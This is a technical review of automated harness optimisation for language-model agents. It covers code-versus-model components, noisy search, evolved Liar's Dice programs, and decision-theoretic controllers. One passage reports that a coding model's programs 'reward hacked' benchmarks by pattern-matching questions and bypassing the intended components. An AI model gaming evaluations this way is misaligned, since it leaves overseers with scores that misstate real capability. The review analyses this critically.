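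The Minesweeper policy shows what the second score added. It first looks for squares that the visible numbers prove to be safe. If there are none, it uses the neighbouring numbers to estimate each square's chance of hiding a mine and picks the square with the lowest chance. For squares with no numbers next to them, it assumes the board has ten mines in total, which Gemini wrote into the code because ten is common on a board of that size. On a board with a different number of mines, this estimate would be wrong whenever the code used it.

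### Choosing between model and code for each component

AutoHarness applies one arrangement to a whole game. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) choose how to implement each component of an agent separately. They specify each component by its name, its inputs and output, and a one-sentence description of its task. An engineer or an optimiser can then implement the component as a model call, a small agent or an ordinary Python function without changing anything else.

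The researchers first wrote agents by hand for 19 tasks, including medical calculations, travel planning and retail support. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, procedures whose steps were fixed in code averaged 64% correct and cost $0.70 per hundred cases. When the model had the same tools but chose the order of steps, it averaged 56% correct and cost $1.66 per hundred cases.

To replace a model call with code, the optimiser collects examples of the component's inputs and outputs from past runs. A strong coding model writes several candidate functions, and the optimiser tests them, sends back the failures and requests improved versions. A function can return no answer, in which case the original model call takes over, so code can handle the regular cases and leave the odd ones to the model. A wrong answer doesn't trigger this fallback, so the optimiser keeps a function only if wrong answers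 are rare on a separate set of examples. With Claude Opus 4.6 writing the functions, code replaced 12 components across 7 of the 13 benchmarks tested.

Kumar and colleagues also applied the method to whole procedures. Across eight tasks, average accuracy rose from 55% with the handwritten procedures to 67%. Two tasks account for the entire gain. Accuracy rose from 21% to 97% on planning trips between cities, and from 61% to 100% on checking basketball transactions against league rules. Average accuracy on the other six tasks fell from 59% to 57%.

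In both successful cases, the coding model had written plain Python that extracts the facts from the question by pattern matching and computes an answer without any model calls. Kumar and colleagues call this "reward hacking" because the code bypassed the components they had meant it to use. But one should expect such programs from a search that keeps whatever scores well, and most of them also worked on new test cases. Pattern matching would probably do much worse on real customers' requests, because the benchmarks' questions are worded more regularly.

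Unlike the searches above, Kumar and colleagues' final step gives code an advantage, because it counts cost as well as accuracy and treats Python as free. It uses a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II, which starts with a group of configurations, each specifying a method and a model for the components. The algorithm combines and randomly alters the better ones over several generations. A configuration stays on the final list if no other is at least as good on both cost and accuracy and better on one. An engineer still has to choose from that list.

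For one puzzle about tracking objects, the options included the same learned procedure with two different models. One scored 86% on the cases used for the search, and the other scored 84% at about a seventh of the cost. Both scored 78% on new cases, so the cheaper one was the better choice. The scores of other choices fell much further on new cases. The best configuration for medical calculations scored 78% on 50 cases during the search but 41.7% on 300 new ones.

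### Sparse rewards and lucky candidates

Search is much harder when a long task gives only one result at the end. Che and colleagues studied this in two card games. In Balatro, the player makes poker hands to reach rising target scores, and between rounds buys cards that change the scoring. In Slay the Spire 2, the player chooses a route through a tower, fights enemies with a deck of cards and adds cards to the deck. A human player makes more than 300 decisions per run in either game, and a bad purchase may not matter until much later.

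GPT-5.4 played the games at a low reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the proposer for ten rounds. The researchers compared three versions of the search. In the first, Meta-Harness, the proposer learned only from the agent's own rollouts. The second added web search, so the proposer could look up rules and strategy guides. In the third, DemoEvolve, the proposer instead received records of nine successful games by human experts, all on the development seeds. The table shows the average round reached in Balatro and the average floor reached in Slay the Spire 2.

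| Harness | Balatro, development | Balatro, held-out | Slay the Spire 2, development | Slay the Spire 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 17.00 | 16.83 | 20.00 | 18.17 |
| Meta-Harness | 19.33 | 16.33 | 23.67 | 23.17 |
| Meta-Harness with web search | 16.67 | 17.00 | 27.44 | 24.83 |
| DemoEvolve | 23.33 | 20.00 | 30.33 | 28.83 |

In Balatro, Meta-Harness appeared to help on the development seeds but did slightly worse than the starting harness on the held-out ones. Meta-Harness did help in Slay the Spire 2, so a search without demonstrations can work in a long game. DemoEvolve did best in both games.

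The underlying difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which of many decisions caused a result. In Liar's Dice, a proposer can often trace a loss to one bad bid, and the same kind of search improved held-out results in all six of Che and colleagues' comparisons for that game. A Balatro run that ends in round 16 might have failed because of a purchase in round 5, a wasteful discard, or unlucky cards. The final score doesn't distinguish between these causes, and the agent's rollouts contain few examples of what it should have done instead.

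Money in Balatro shows how demonstrations help. A proposer can see from failed rollouts that the agent overspends, but it tends to respond with a general rule against buying. Strategy guides also recommend saving, but an agent that always saves may not buy the cards it needs to survive. The human games show when experts save and when they spend, so the proposer can write a rule that applies only in the right situations. Over rounds 19 to 23, the experts held $62 on average, the DemoEvolve agent $55 and the starting agent $7. Runs that had already ended count as $0, so these averages reflect survival as well as saving. The gains also seem to depend on turning the demonstrations into a harness, since putting summaries of the same games in the model's prompt didn't raise held-out scores.

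The other difficulty is luck, because each candidate played only one game on each of three development seeds during the search. Suppose 20 candidates, about the number in one of these searches, are all equally good, and the result of a single game has a standard deviation of *σ*. The average of three games then has a standard deviation of *σ*/√3, or 0.58*σ*. If the results are roughly normal, the highest of 20 such averages will be about 1.87 × 0.58*σ* = 1.1*σ* above the true value. The search will therefore pick a candidate that looks considerably better than the others even though they are all equally good.

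Something like this seems to have happened in Balatro. The edit in Meta-Harness's winning candidate never took effect because of a bug, so its advantage of 2.33 rounds on the development seeds was probably chance. That advantage was measured over nine fresh games after the search had finished, so even nine-game averages are evidently noisy.

The same noise affects the evidence for demonstrations. In Balatro, DemoEvolve's lead over the starting harness was 3.17 rounds on the two held-out seeds, based on six games with each harness. Over all five seeds the lead was 5.07 rounds, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.60 to 8.67, but the human experts had played three of those seeds. The evidence from Slay the Spire 2 is stronger. DemoEvolve's agent cleared the first act in all six held-out games, compared with one of six for the starting harness. Che and colleagues ran each search only once per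 game, so it is unclear how much the results would vary across repeated searches.

The samples are small because of cost. In one Balatro search, the roughly 60 development games cost about $128 in model calls, not counting the proposer. Halving the noise in each candidate's score would take four times as many games.

More recent optimisers face the same problem on other tasks. Ursekar and colleagues gave theirs a set of validation cases for choosing between candidates and kept a separate test set. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the chosen harness's test score was lower than the best validation score from the search. The researchers acknowledge that harder test cases could explain some of this, but an optimiser's own best score is not a safe estimate of how its harness will perform.

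They also found that good harnesses are difficult to improve. They measured the gain as the share of the possible improvement that the optimiser achieved:

*g* = (new score − starting score)/(1 − starting score)

On GAIA, a collection of multi-step questions for general assistants, the average gain was 0.310 from a starting harness that didn't work at all, 0.163 from one that scored 0.475, and 0.023 from one that scored 0.596. Command-line tasks showed the same pattern. Large reported gains may therefore be due as much to a weak starting harness as to a good search.

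### What the engineer still has to decide

Someone still has to set up an automatic search. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated optimisation, and they suspect that difficult setup is a major reason. They studied three setup decisions that research papers rarely discuss: which program the search starts from, how much of each run the optimiser receives, and how many runs it receives before each change.

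The second of these is directly relevant to credit assignment. Nie and colleagues had a language model improve Python programs that play Atari games. In one version, the model revised the program after each move and its immediate reward, and in the other, after a longer stretch of play. Revising after longer stretches worked better in four games, including Space Invaders, where a shot earns its reward only later. Revising after each move worked better in the other four, including Freeway, where frequent corrections may matter more than seeing delayed effects.

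The starting program can matter even when it contains no strategy. In two data-science competitions, the optimiser started with either one large function to fill in or several small ones with equivalent instructions. In the competition to predict house prices, the best result from the single function beat 75.6% of human entries, compared with 54.6% for the small functions. In the other competition, the small functions did better, beating 86.6% of entries compared with 72.7%. Each figure is the best of five attempts, and in the second competition the two starting programs led to almost the same average accuracy.

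They then varied all three decisions together while Claude Sonnet 5 improved a harness for command-line tasks. Scores ranged from 33% to 80%, and the best settings on one benchmark were not the best on another. But each score came from only 15 tasks, so its standard error could be as high as 13 percentage points, and chance could explain much of the range.

Since an optimiser can read only so much text at once, showing it more runs means showing less of each. If it sees *B* tasks and *L* steps of each, the length of its input is roughly

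*C* ≈ *c*(code) + *B* × (*c*(task) + *c*(step) × *L*)

where *c*(code) is the length of the program, *c*(task) the length of a task's instructions and *c*(step) the length of one recorded step. From experiments on the command-line tasks, Nie and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that sets *L* to about two-thirds of *c*(task)/*c*(step). For those tasks, this means about 8 steps. For a set of software-engineering tasks with much longer instructions, it means about 51, and there the rule came within 0.008 of the best score they found at each input length. But they compared only three settings at each length. When they derived the rule from the software tasks and applied it to the command-line ones, it did less well, and at one input length it picked a setting that scored 0.441 when another scored 0.626.

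## What does the resulting code compute? A worked example from Liar's Dice

In Liar's Dice, the search produced short programs that estimate how likely a bid is to be true and use the estimate to choose an action. Che and colleagues published simplified sketches of three of them, each a few lines long. Two of the sketches can choose opposite actions in the same position, and all three depend on assumptions about the opponent.

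Che and colleagues used two versions of the game, both for two players. Small3 is the three-dice game from the opening example, in which the loser of a challenge loses a die. In OneCall-Wild1, each player has five dice and the first challenge ends the match. Ones are wild in this version, so they count towards a bid on any face until a player bids on ones.

Rules differ on which bids count as higher. In this example, a raise must name more dice than the last bid, or the same number of dice with a higher face, so "three fives" and "four twos" both beat "three fours". The example hands are made up to illustrate the programs, and none comes from Che and colleagues' games.

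### How likely is a bid to be true?

An agent can see its own dice, so it only has to estimate the opponent's. Suppose a bid needs *m* more matching dice than the agent holds. The opponent has *n* dice, and each of them matches with probability *r*. The chance that the bid is true is

*p* = sum over *j* from *m* to *n* of C(*n*, *j*) × *r*^*j* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* dice out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *j* hidden dice match, and the whole sum is known as a binomial tail. If the agent already holds enough matching dice, *p* is 1.

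In Small3, a random die matches with probability 1/6, so *p* can take only a few values between 0 and 1:

| Matching dice needed from the opponent | Opponent has 3 dice | Opponent has 2 dice | Opponent has 1 die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1% | 30.6% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 2.8% | impossible |
| 3 | 0.5% | impossible | impossible |

An agent holds two fours and a two, and its opponent, who has three dice, has just bid three fours. The bid is true if the opponent has at least one four. The chance that the opponent has none is (5/6)³ = 125/216, so the bid is true with probability 91/216, or 42%. A raise to four fours would be true only if the opponent had at least two, which has probability 16/216, or 7%.

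Wild ones make the calculation easier to get wrong. In OneCall-Wild1, a hidden die matches a bid on fours if it shows a four or a one, so *r* doubles to 1/3. Suppose the agent holds a one, a two, a three and two fours, and the bid is five fours. Three of its dice match, so the bid is true if at least two of the opponent's five dice also match, which happens 54% of the time. But if somebody has already bid on ones, the agent's own one no longer counts and *r* falls back to 1/6. The opponent must then have at least three fours, and the chance drops to 4%. Forgetting a single bid from earlier in the match can therefore lead the agent to the wrong decision.

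Working out which bids are legal seems easier. Lou and colleagues' search produced working code for this in only five steps, for the small version of Liar's Dice that Che and colleagues call Small3.

### Fixed cut-offs for Qwen-3.5-4B

The simplest program comes from games of Small3 in which Qwen-3.5-4B played against itself. In outline, it works like this:

```
read the dice and the current bid from the game text
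if nobody has bid: make an opening bid
p = chance that the current bid is true
if p is below 0.30: challenge
otherwise: find the lowest legal raise that is
           at least 0.50 likely to be true, and bid it
```

The first line turns the game's text into numbers, and the second calls a separate function, which the sketch omits, to handle the start of a round. The rest uses two fixed cut-offs, one for challenging and one for raising. The sketch doesn't calculate either cut-off from what the player could gain or lose.

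The cut-offs are less precise than they look. If the hidden dice are random, only two values in the table above reach 30%. The program therefore challenges unless its own dice already make the bid true, or the bid needs just one die from an opponent who has at least two. A cut-off of 20% would give the same decisions, but one of 31% would not. No value in the table reaches the second cut-off of 50%, so the program raises only to bids that its own dice make true. An opponent who knew this could work out part of the program's hand from every raise.

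With two fours and a two against a bid of three fours, the program doesn't challenge, because the bid's 42% chance of being true is above its cut-off. But it has no acceptable raise, because its best option, four fours, has only a 7% chance of being true. The sketch doesn't specify what happens next. The full program might challenge after all, make the raise anyway or query the model. The choice matters because challenging wins 58% of the time, whereas a raise to four fours loses 93% of the time if the opponent challenges it. The same gap appears whenever exactly two of an agent's three dice match a bid of three and the opponent has at least two dice left.

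### Expected values for GPT-5.4

The program from GPT-5.4's games against itself in Small3 avoids this gap, because it scores every action and takes the best one, even if all the scores are poor:

```
r = chance that a hidden die shows each face,
    estimated from the opponent's bids this round
p = chance that the current bid is true, using r
score of challenging = 2 × (1 − p) − 1
for each legal raise:
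    s = chance that the raise is true, using r
    score of this raise = 2 × s − 1
choose the action with the highest score
```

The scores are expected values, again with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The code counts a raise as a win if the new bid is true, which has probability *s*. Challenging therefore scores higher whenever *p* + *s* is less than 1. The stake doesn't affect the comparison, because one player loses one die in either case.

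Long before language models wrote this comparison, Burcsi and Nagy (2014) used it in a strategy they designed by hand in *Endgame Strategies and Simulation Results for the Liar's Dice Game*. Their strategy raises when the best raise is more likely to be true than the current bid is to be false. They also tried adjusting it for how often the neighbouring players had bluffed or challenged wrongly. Their simulations suggested only tentatively that slightly bolder raising might help, and this result is hard to use because the signs in their formula are the reverse of their description.

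With two fours and a two in hand, the program challenges the bid of three fours because challenging has the highest expected value if the hidden dice are random. Challenging scores 2 × 125/216 − 1 = 0.16. Raising to four fours scores 2 × 16/216 − 1 = −0.85, and every other legal raise scores less.

### What the opponent's bids change

The first line of GPT-5.4's program can reverse this decision. An opponent who bids three fours probably has more fours than chance would give it, so *r* should be above 1/6. For this hand, the two probabilities are

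*p* = 1 − (1 − *r*)³ and *s* = 3*r*² − 2*r*³

Setting *p* + *s* = 1 gives *r*³ − 3*r* + 1 = 0, whose relevant solution is *r* ≈ 0.35. The program challenges if *r*, the probability that each hidden die shows a four, is below this value, and raises to four fours if it is above. For the program to switch from challenging to raising, the opponent's bid would have to slightly more than double the probability of a four on each hidden die. At the switching point, both actions score about −0.44, so the program would be choosing between two losing options.

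The sketch leaves out how the program gets from bids to *r*, which is the hardest part of the estimate. It also treats the hidden dice as independent, which can overstate the case for raising. Suppose the bid is evidence only that the opponent holds at least one four. The chance that an opponent with at least one four holds two or more is 16/91, or 18%, so a higher bid is unlikely to be true even if the current one certainly is. Raising is then the better choice only if the current bid is at least 85% likely to be true. A program that increases the chance of a four on each of the three dice starts raising at 72%, because it also makes second and third fours more likely.

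A prior based on an opponent's bids should work well when those bids reveal the opponent's hand, as the language models' bids did in Liar's Poker. If the opponent bluffs often, the same prior would make the program raise when it should challenge.

### What if the opponent doesn't challenge?

The score 2*s* − 1 is right only if the opponent challenges the raise immediately. The opponent can also raise again, and then the round no longer depends on whether the agent's bid was true. Ignoring this possibility can distort the choice in either direction, as shown by two example hands that each assume three random hidden dice.

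| Agent's dice | Opponent's bid | Chance of winning a challenge | Best raise, and chance that it is true | Fixed cut-offs | Expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 2 | Three fours | 58% | Four fours, 7% | No action specified | Challenge |
| 5, 5, 2 | Two fours | 93% | Two fives, 100% | Challenge | Raise |

In the second hand, the expected-value rule raises to two fives, although challenging has a 93% chance of winning the round immediately. The rule scores the raise as a certain win because the agent holds both fives. But a true bid wins the round only if the opponent challenges it. If the opponent raises instead, the agent faces a new decision that it may get wrong. Raising is better only if the agent would eventually win more than 93% of such rounds, which seems unlikely against a competent opponent. Qwen's cruder program challenges here, which is probably the right move.

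The expected-value rule makes the opposite error in the first hand, where a bluff can be worth making if the opponent rarely challenges. Suppose the agent raises to four fours, and the opponent either challenges or raises to five fours, regardless of its dice. The agent would challenge five fours and almost always win. Raising to four fours would then be better than challenging straight away if the opponent challenged less than about 45% of the time. The rule can't identify this bluff because it doesn't include an estimate of how often the opponent challenges.

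Such an estimate would need a model of the opponent's strategy and some way to look further ahead. Lou and colleagues tried full policies only in one-player games. They expected that a two-player policy would often need to search through possible continuations during play, and that their method would then also have to generate a simulator of the game. The Liar's Dice programs avoid the problem by looking only one bid ahead.

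### Why always taking the best-scoring action can be a weakness

Good play in Liar's Dice includes bluffing. Burcsi and Nagy found an exact solution for the last stage of the game, when each player has one die left and no face is wild. In one optimal strategy, the first player bids honestly with any die except a one. With a one, the player picks a higher face at random and claims to have it. Bidding honestly with a one would be hopeless, because the opponent can always make a true higher bid, whatever die it holds.

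Their formula gives the first player a 16/36 chance of winning with six-sided dice, or 44%. A player who always bid honestly and challenged every reply would win 15/36, or 42%, against the best response. Bluffing therefore wins only one more game in 36 at this stage. The benefit comes from including some false bids among the true ones, and these don't have to be chosen at random. A player who always turned a one into a bid of one six would also win 16 games in 36.

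Larger games with hidden information often do require randomness. As *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* explains, an action that a player takes only with certain hands gives the opponent information about that player's hand. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, a player may have to choose randomly among several actions with fixed probabilities. These actions all have the same expected value, so a program that takes the highest-scoring action has no basis for choosing between them. If it breaks ties the same way each time, it becomes predictable.

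*SAGE* uses a smaller version of Liar's Dice, with two three-sided dice per player and ones wild. In one state, the equilibrium policy challenges 18% of the time, makes one raise 37% of the time, and makes another 45% of the time. The published sketches of the three evolved programs show no step that randomizes among actions like this.

How much this matters depends on the opponent. In the same paper, a program that played an approximate equilibrium without any language model won 68.3% of games against six types of opponent, including bluffers, honest bidders and random players. A language model reasoning freely won 60.8%. With 360 games each, the gap is only about twice its standard error. The full SAGE agent, which starts from the equilibrium and adapts to the opponent's habits, won 74.7%. Equilibrium play protects against clever opponents but wins less than it could against weak ones.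 Predictable rules may therefore be good enough against the models that Che and colleagues used as opponents, but do worse against anyone who studies the rules.

### A guard against raising too far

The third program comes from GPT-5.4's games of OneCall-Wild1. It deals with a specific mistake, in which an agent keeps raising the same face after the bids have become implausible:

```
p = chance that the current bid is true,
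    counting ones as wild if they still are
b = the best available raise
s = chance that b is true, given the opponent's last bid
if the agent's own contribution is at least 2
   and (1 − p) is greater than s + margin:
    challenge
otherwise:
    raise to b
```

This program compares probabilities of winning, between 0 and 1, instead of scores between −1 and +1. Both scales give the same ranking, except that the program also applies a margin, so it keeps raising unless challenging is clearly better. The sketch doesn't give a value for the margin or define the agent's "own contribution", which is probably the number of its own dice that match the bid.

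The earlier hand of a one, a two, a three and two fours illustrates the guard. If the opponent's dice are random, a challenge to a bid of five fours wins 46% of the time, and the best raise, six fours, is true 21% of the time. The agent has three matching dice, so the guard forces a challenge if the margin is smaller than 0.25.

The estimate *s* uses what Che and colleagues call a "pile-on" model, which treats the opponent's last bid as evidence about its dice. The advantage of challenging disappears if each hidden die matches with probability 0.41 instead of 0.33 and the program uses that figure for both bids. In the Small3 hand, the corresponding probability had to more than double before the action changed. Small errors in estimating the opponent's dice therefore matter more in OneCall-Wild1, where one wrong challenge also loses the match.

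The paper describes this code as an override that still allows for the model's analysis and recommendations in unclear positions. The simplified sketch doesn't show where that input is used, because it ends with the code either challenging or raising.

### How well the programs played

Che and colleagues tested the evolved harnesses in three pairings for each version of the game: GPT-5.4 against itself, Qwen-3.5-4B against GPT-5.4, and Qwen-3.5-4B against itself. GPT-5.4 used low reasoning effort throughout. For each of the six combinations, they used the development games to select one harness, then compared it with the starting harness on 30 held-out seeds. They played each seed twice, swapping seats, so that neither harness went first more often. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

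The average reward rose from 0.392 to 0.800, and all six combinations improved. A starting average below 0.5 is expected because two of the six combinations matched the small Qwen model against GPT-5.4. If the opponents in the other four kept the starting harness, those four should have started near 0.5, so Qwen would have averaged about 0.18 against GPT-5.4.

The improvement is too large to be luck in the test games. With 30 seeds, the standard error of each harness's average reward is at most 0.09, and it is smaller for the average over six combinations. But a high reward in Small3 doesn't require near-perfect decisions, because a match consists of several challenges. An agent that won two-thirds of its challenges would win about 79% of its matches, ignoring the effect of having fewer dice later.

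The result is good evidence that the search improved the agents, but it is much less clear which part of the code produced the gain. The evolved harnesses also parse the game text, prevent illegal bids, repair badly formed ones and choose opening bids. Che and colleagues kept games with invalid actions in the results, which is right for measuring the whole agent, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding these errors. They didn't test versions with only the legality checks or only the probability calculations, so we can't tell how much the expected-value rule contributed.

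The held-out games also changed the dice, but each harness still played the same kind of opponent as in the search, so a rule that exploited that opponent's habits would have scored well in both. A test against unfamiliar opponents, especially ones that bluff or adapt, would be more demanding.

Che and colleagues chose Liar's Dice because they expected the search to work there, since losses are easy to trace. The search succeeded with few games, as most candidates played on only five development seeds. In one search, two candidates tied at 0.700, and the later one was selected under a rule fixed in advance. The selected programs are therefore good harnesses that the search happened to find, and another search might well have produced different cut-offs or a different way of scoring raises.

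### Did the stronger model keep more of the work?

Che and colleagues conclude from these programs that the search left some of the strategic judgment to GPT-5.4 and almost none to Qwen. This is plausible because the search rewards only winning.

The programs are weak evidence for it, because Che and colleagues picked them from the selected harnesses to illustrate the findings, and only two come from the same version of the game. GPT-5.4's program for Small3 also contains more calculation than Qwen's, and its last line chooses an action by score. The paper describes a remaining role for GPT-5.4 in judging strategy or putting the action into words, but it doesn't report how often the model's judgment changed a move. Counting the model calls and the turns on which the code overrode the model would show how the work was divided.

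The opponents also differed. Qwen's program developed in games against Qwen, and GPT-5.4's in games against GPT-5.4. Simple cut-offs may have been enough to beat a weak opponent, while a stronger one may have made it worthwhile to draw inferences from its bids. The harness evolved for Qwen against GPT-5.4 could help separate these explanations, because it pairs the weak model with the strong opponent. If its code also used simple cut-offs, the model inside the harness would be the more likely cause. Che and colleagues report that this harness did better than the starting one, but they don't describe its code.

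## Can the decisions be solved mathematically instead of written by a model?

A coding model wrote the cut-offs in the Liar's Dice programs, and the search kept them because the programs won games. Someone who knows the probabilities and costs in a task can instead calculate the best action for each situation, as operations researchers have done for stock control since the 1950s. In October 2026, Vatsa and Eiers applied this approach to language-model agents. They call such an agent a Bellman language model, after Richard Bellman, whose equation defines the best action in each situation.

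A solver chose the moves, but a coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5) still wrote the program, which was 300 to 1,250 lines of Python for each kind of task.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states and moves, where each move has a cost and leads to other states with known probabilities. A state is a summary of the situation, such as which faults a support agent has already ruled out. "Markov", after the mathematician Andrey Markov, means that once we know the state and the move, knowing the earlier history doesn't help predict what will happen next.

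A policy gives a move for every state, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost. Let *V*(*s*) be the expected cost of finishing the task from state *s* under the best policy. Bellman's equation is

*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + sum over *s*′ of *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′)]

where *c*(*s*, *a*) is the cost of move *a* and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that it leads to state *s*′. The best move is the one with the lowest sum of its own cost and the expected cost of everything after it. Since *V* appears on both sides, the solver starts with a guess for every state, calculates the right-hand side, and repeats with the new values until they stop changing. This procedure, value iteration, finds the best policy as long as costs add up from step to step and a policy that never finishes the task has infinite cost.

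The solver's policy is optimal only for the states and probabilities it is given. If one state covers two situations that need different moves, the policy will be wrong in at least one of them. Suppose each move's expected cost differs by at most *ε* between any two situations in the same state. Vatsa and Eiers prove that a policy that picks the best move on average in each state then loses at most 2*ε* per decision.

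The agent often can't see the fact that matters most, such as whether a failed test reveals a real bug. The process is then partially observable, and the policy has to choose actions based on a belief, which is a probability for each possible value of the hidden fact. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each observation.

### From past conversations to a controller

Vatsa and Eiers explain their method using the example of a customer who can't send picture messages. The customer may be abroad with roaming switched off, the phone may be in airplane mode, or its network setting may allow only 2G. A customer can have several of these faults at once. The agent has one check for each fault, which finds and fixes it.

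The first step is to convert past conversations into states, using simple rules such as phrase searches to extract the few facts that the next move depends on. For example, "I'm in France" and "I'm travelling overseas" are both recorded as the fact that the customer is abroad. In the full version of this task, 1,721 training conversations contained 18,254 distinct agent messages but only 69 states, and the last 179 conversations added no new states. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* conversations in a row add no new states, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/*n* of similar conversations will add one. Here, that limit is 1.7%. In the tests, 2 of 965 conversations reached a new state.

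The next step is to estimate probabilities by counting past cases. In the example, roaming was the problem in six of eight cases, a probability of 0.75, and airplane mode and the network setting were each the problem in four, a probability of 0.5. The calculation weighs these probabilities against the number of customer turns each check takes, which is one for roaming, one for airplane mode and two for the network setting. When there are few past cases, it can start with a language model's own estimates and then correct them using the counts.

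The solver then orders the checks by probability per turn. Roaming scores 0.75, airplane mode 0.5 and the network setting 0.25, so the agent asks about travel first and the network setting last. Three of the eight past customers had only the roaming fault and would finish after one turn. One would finish after two turns, with the airplane check. The other four had the network fault and would need all four turns. The total is 3 + 2 + 16 = 21 turns, and the other five orders take between 22 and 30.

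This ranking rule dates from the 1970s. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) derives it for a device with exactly one fault by swapping neighbouring steps. Neighbouring checks 1 and 2 take times *c*₁ and *c*₂ and find faults with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. Doing check 2 first delays everyone with fault 1 by *c*₂, which adds an average delay of *p*₁*c*₂. Doing check 1 first adds *p*₂*c*₁ in the same way, and the order makes no difference to anyone else. Check 1 should come first if *p*₁*c*₂ is greater than *p*₂*c*₁, which is the same as *p*₁/*c*₁ being greater than *p*₂/*c*₂. With several faults at once, as on the phone, the rule is only an approximation.

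Finally, the policy runs as a controller around the model. The controller sends a prepared question or makes a tool call whenever the state determines what to send, and leaves the other turns to the model. It also reads the model's replies so it can take over again. If the model tries to hand the customer to a person while checks remain and nothing prevents a fix, the controller blocks the handoff, lists the remaining checks and asks the model again, up to three times in a conversation.

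One of the test tasks had all three faults from the example. Qwen3.8-27B, working alone, fixed the airplane mode and the network setting but never asked about travel. It told the customer that it had run out of steps and transferred the customer to a person. With the controller, the agent asked about travel, learned that the customer was in France, and switched on roaming with a tool call. The agent fixed all three faults without calling the model.

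### Deriving thresholds from costs

Mozilla's failed software tests show how stated costs produce a threshold rule. Software companies run automatic tests whenever developers change the code, a practice called continuous integration. A failure can mean that the change broke something, which is called a regression, or it can be a false alarm. Mozilla's *Debugging Intermittent Test Failures* explains that a test may pass on a developer's own computer but fail occasionally when busy machines run it thousands of times.

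Let *b* be the probability that a failure is a regression. Vatsa and Eiers assume that missing a regression wastes two hours of a developer's time, that withdrawing a good change wastes one hour, and that asking a person to investigate takes 15 minutes.

| Move | Hours lost if it is a regression | Hours lost if it is intermittent | Expected hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as intermittent | 2 | 0 | 2*b* |
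| Back out the change | 0 | 1 | 1 − *b* |
| Escalate to a person | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Marking the failure as intermittent has a lower expected loss than escalating when 2*b* is below 0.25, which means *b* is below 0.125. Backing out has a lower expected loss than escalating when 1 − *b* is below 0.25, which means *b* is above 0.75. Between these values of *b*, the agent should escalate.

Pauker and Kassirer proposed the same reasoning for medical decisions in the 1970s, although it has seen little use outside teaching. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) reviews their rule, which is to treat a patient if the probability of disease is above 1/(*r* + 1). Here *r* is the harm of failing to treat a sick patient divided by the harm of treating a healthy one. For Mozilla's tests *r* is 2, so an agent that couldn't escalate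 would have a single threshold at 1/3. At that point, either remaining move loses 40 minutes on average, which is why a 15-minute escalation is the best choice over such a wide range. If escalation took 30 minutes, the thresholds would move to 0.25 and 0.5, and if it took more than 40 minutes, it would never be the best move. An engineer can get these thresholds by changing one number, without collecting new data or searching for a new program.

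The thresholds apply only when more information isn't worth getting, whether by rerunning the test or by having a language model read the error log. Suppose *b* is 0.5, a regression always fails again, and an intermittent failure passes on a second run 80% of the time. If the rerun passes, the failure was intermittent and the agent loses nothing by marking it so. If the rerun fails, which happens 60% of the time, *b* rises to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and the agent loses 10 minutes on average by backing out the change. Rerunning first therefore loses 6 minutes on average, plus a small charge for the machine, compared with 15 minutes for escalating immediately.

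### Which errors in the probabilities matter?

An error in *b* affects the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of a threshold. If the estimate is 0.3 and the true value is 0.5, the agent escalates either way. If the estimate is 0.8 and the true value is 0.7, the agent backs out a change when it should have escalated. Backing out loses 18 minutes on average and escalating loses 15, so the mistake adds only 3 minutes. The added loss grows as the true value gets further from the threshold. If the true value were 0.3, backing out would lose 42 minutes on average.

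This makes calibration important near the thresholds. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the failures given an 80% probability turn out to be regressions. Vatsa and Eiers checked an early version of their controller on 198 failures. In the group with the highest probabilities, where the controller backed out changes, 51 of 71 failures (72%) were regressions, slightly below the 75% at which backing out becomes worthwhile. After they recalibrated the weight the controller gives each piece of evidence, the cost fell from $16.18 to $14.16 per failure on a separate set of 169 failures.

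But the evidence that calibration helped is mixed. With 71 cases, the standard error of the 72% is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 75%. Vatsa and Eiers also scored the controllers on 1,173 failures, simulating the results of reruns that Mozilla never made. The version without calibration cost less in three of the four simulations.

On the 169 failures with real results for every rerun, the controller didn't beat a very simple rule:

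| Method | Cost per failure |
|---|---|
| Rerun once, then escalate | $13.23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, given the same prices and probabilities | $13.23 |
| Solved policy, calibrated | $14.16 |
| Solved policy, not calibrated | $16.18 |
| Treat the more likely explanation as certain | $32.79 |

The difference between the calibrated policy and the simple rule isn't significant, with a 95% interval from $1.32 in the policy's favour to $3.22 against it. At the stated price of developer time, escalating every failure immediately would cost $16.11, so the uncalibrated controller saved nothing. These failures may not be typical, because Mozilla had already rerun each of them at least twice. The solved policies did better in simulations, but Vatsa and Eiers don't count this as evidence, since a simulation can rest on the same assumptions as the controller.

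The last row of the table shows the value of tracking uncertainty. A controller that treats the more likely explanation as certain has no reason to escalate. When *b* is just under 0.5, it marks the failure as intermittent and loses almost an hour on average.

### Results in phone support

The strongest results for the method come from telecom support. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer with a faulty phone. The support agent can change the customer's account but has to ask the customer to check or change anything on the phone. A program creates tasks by combining faults and decides success by checking whether the phone works at the end. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the telecom tasks.

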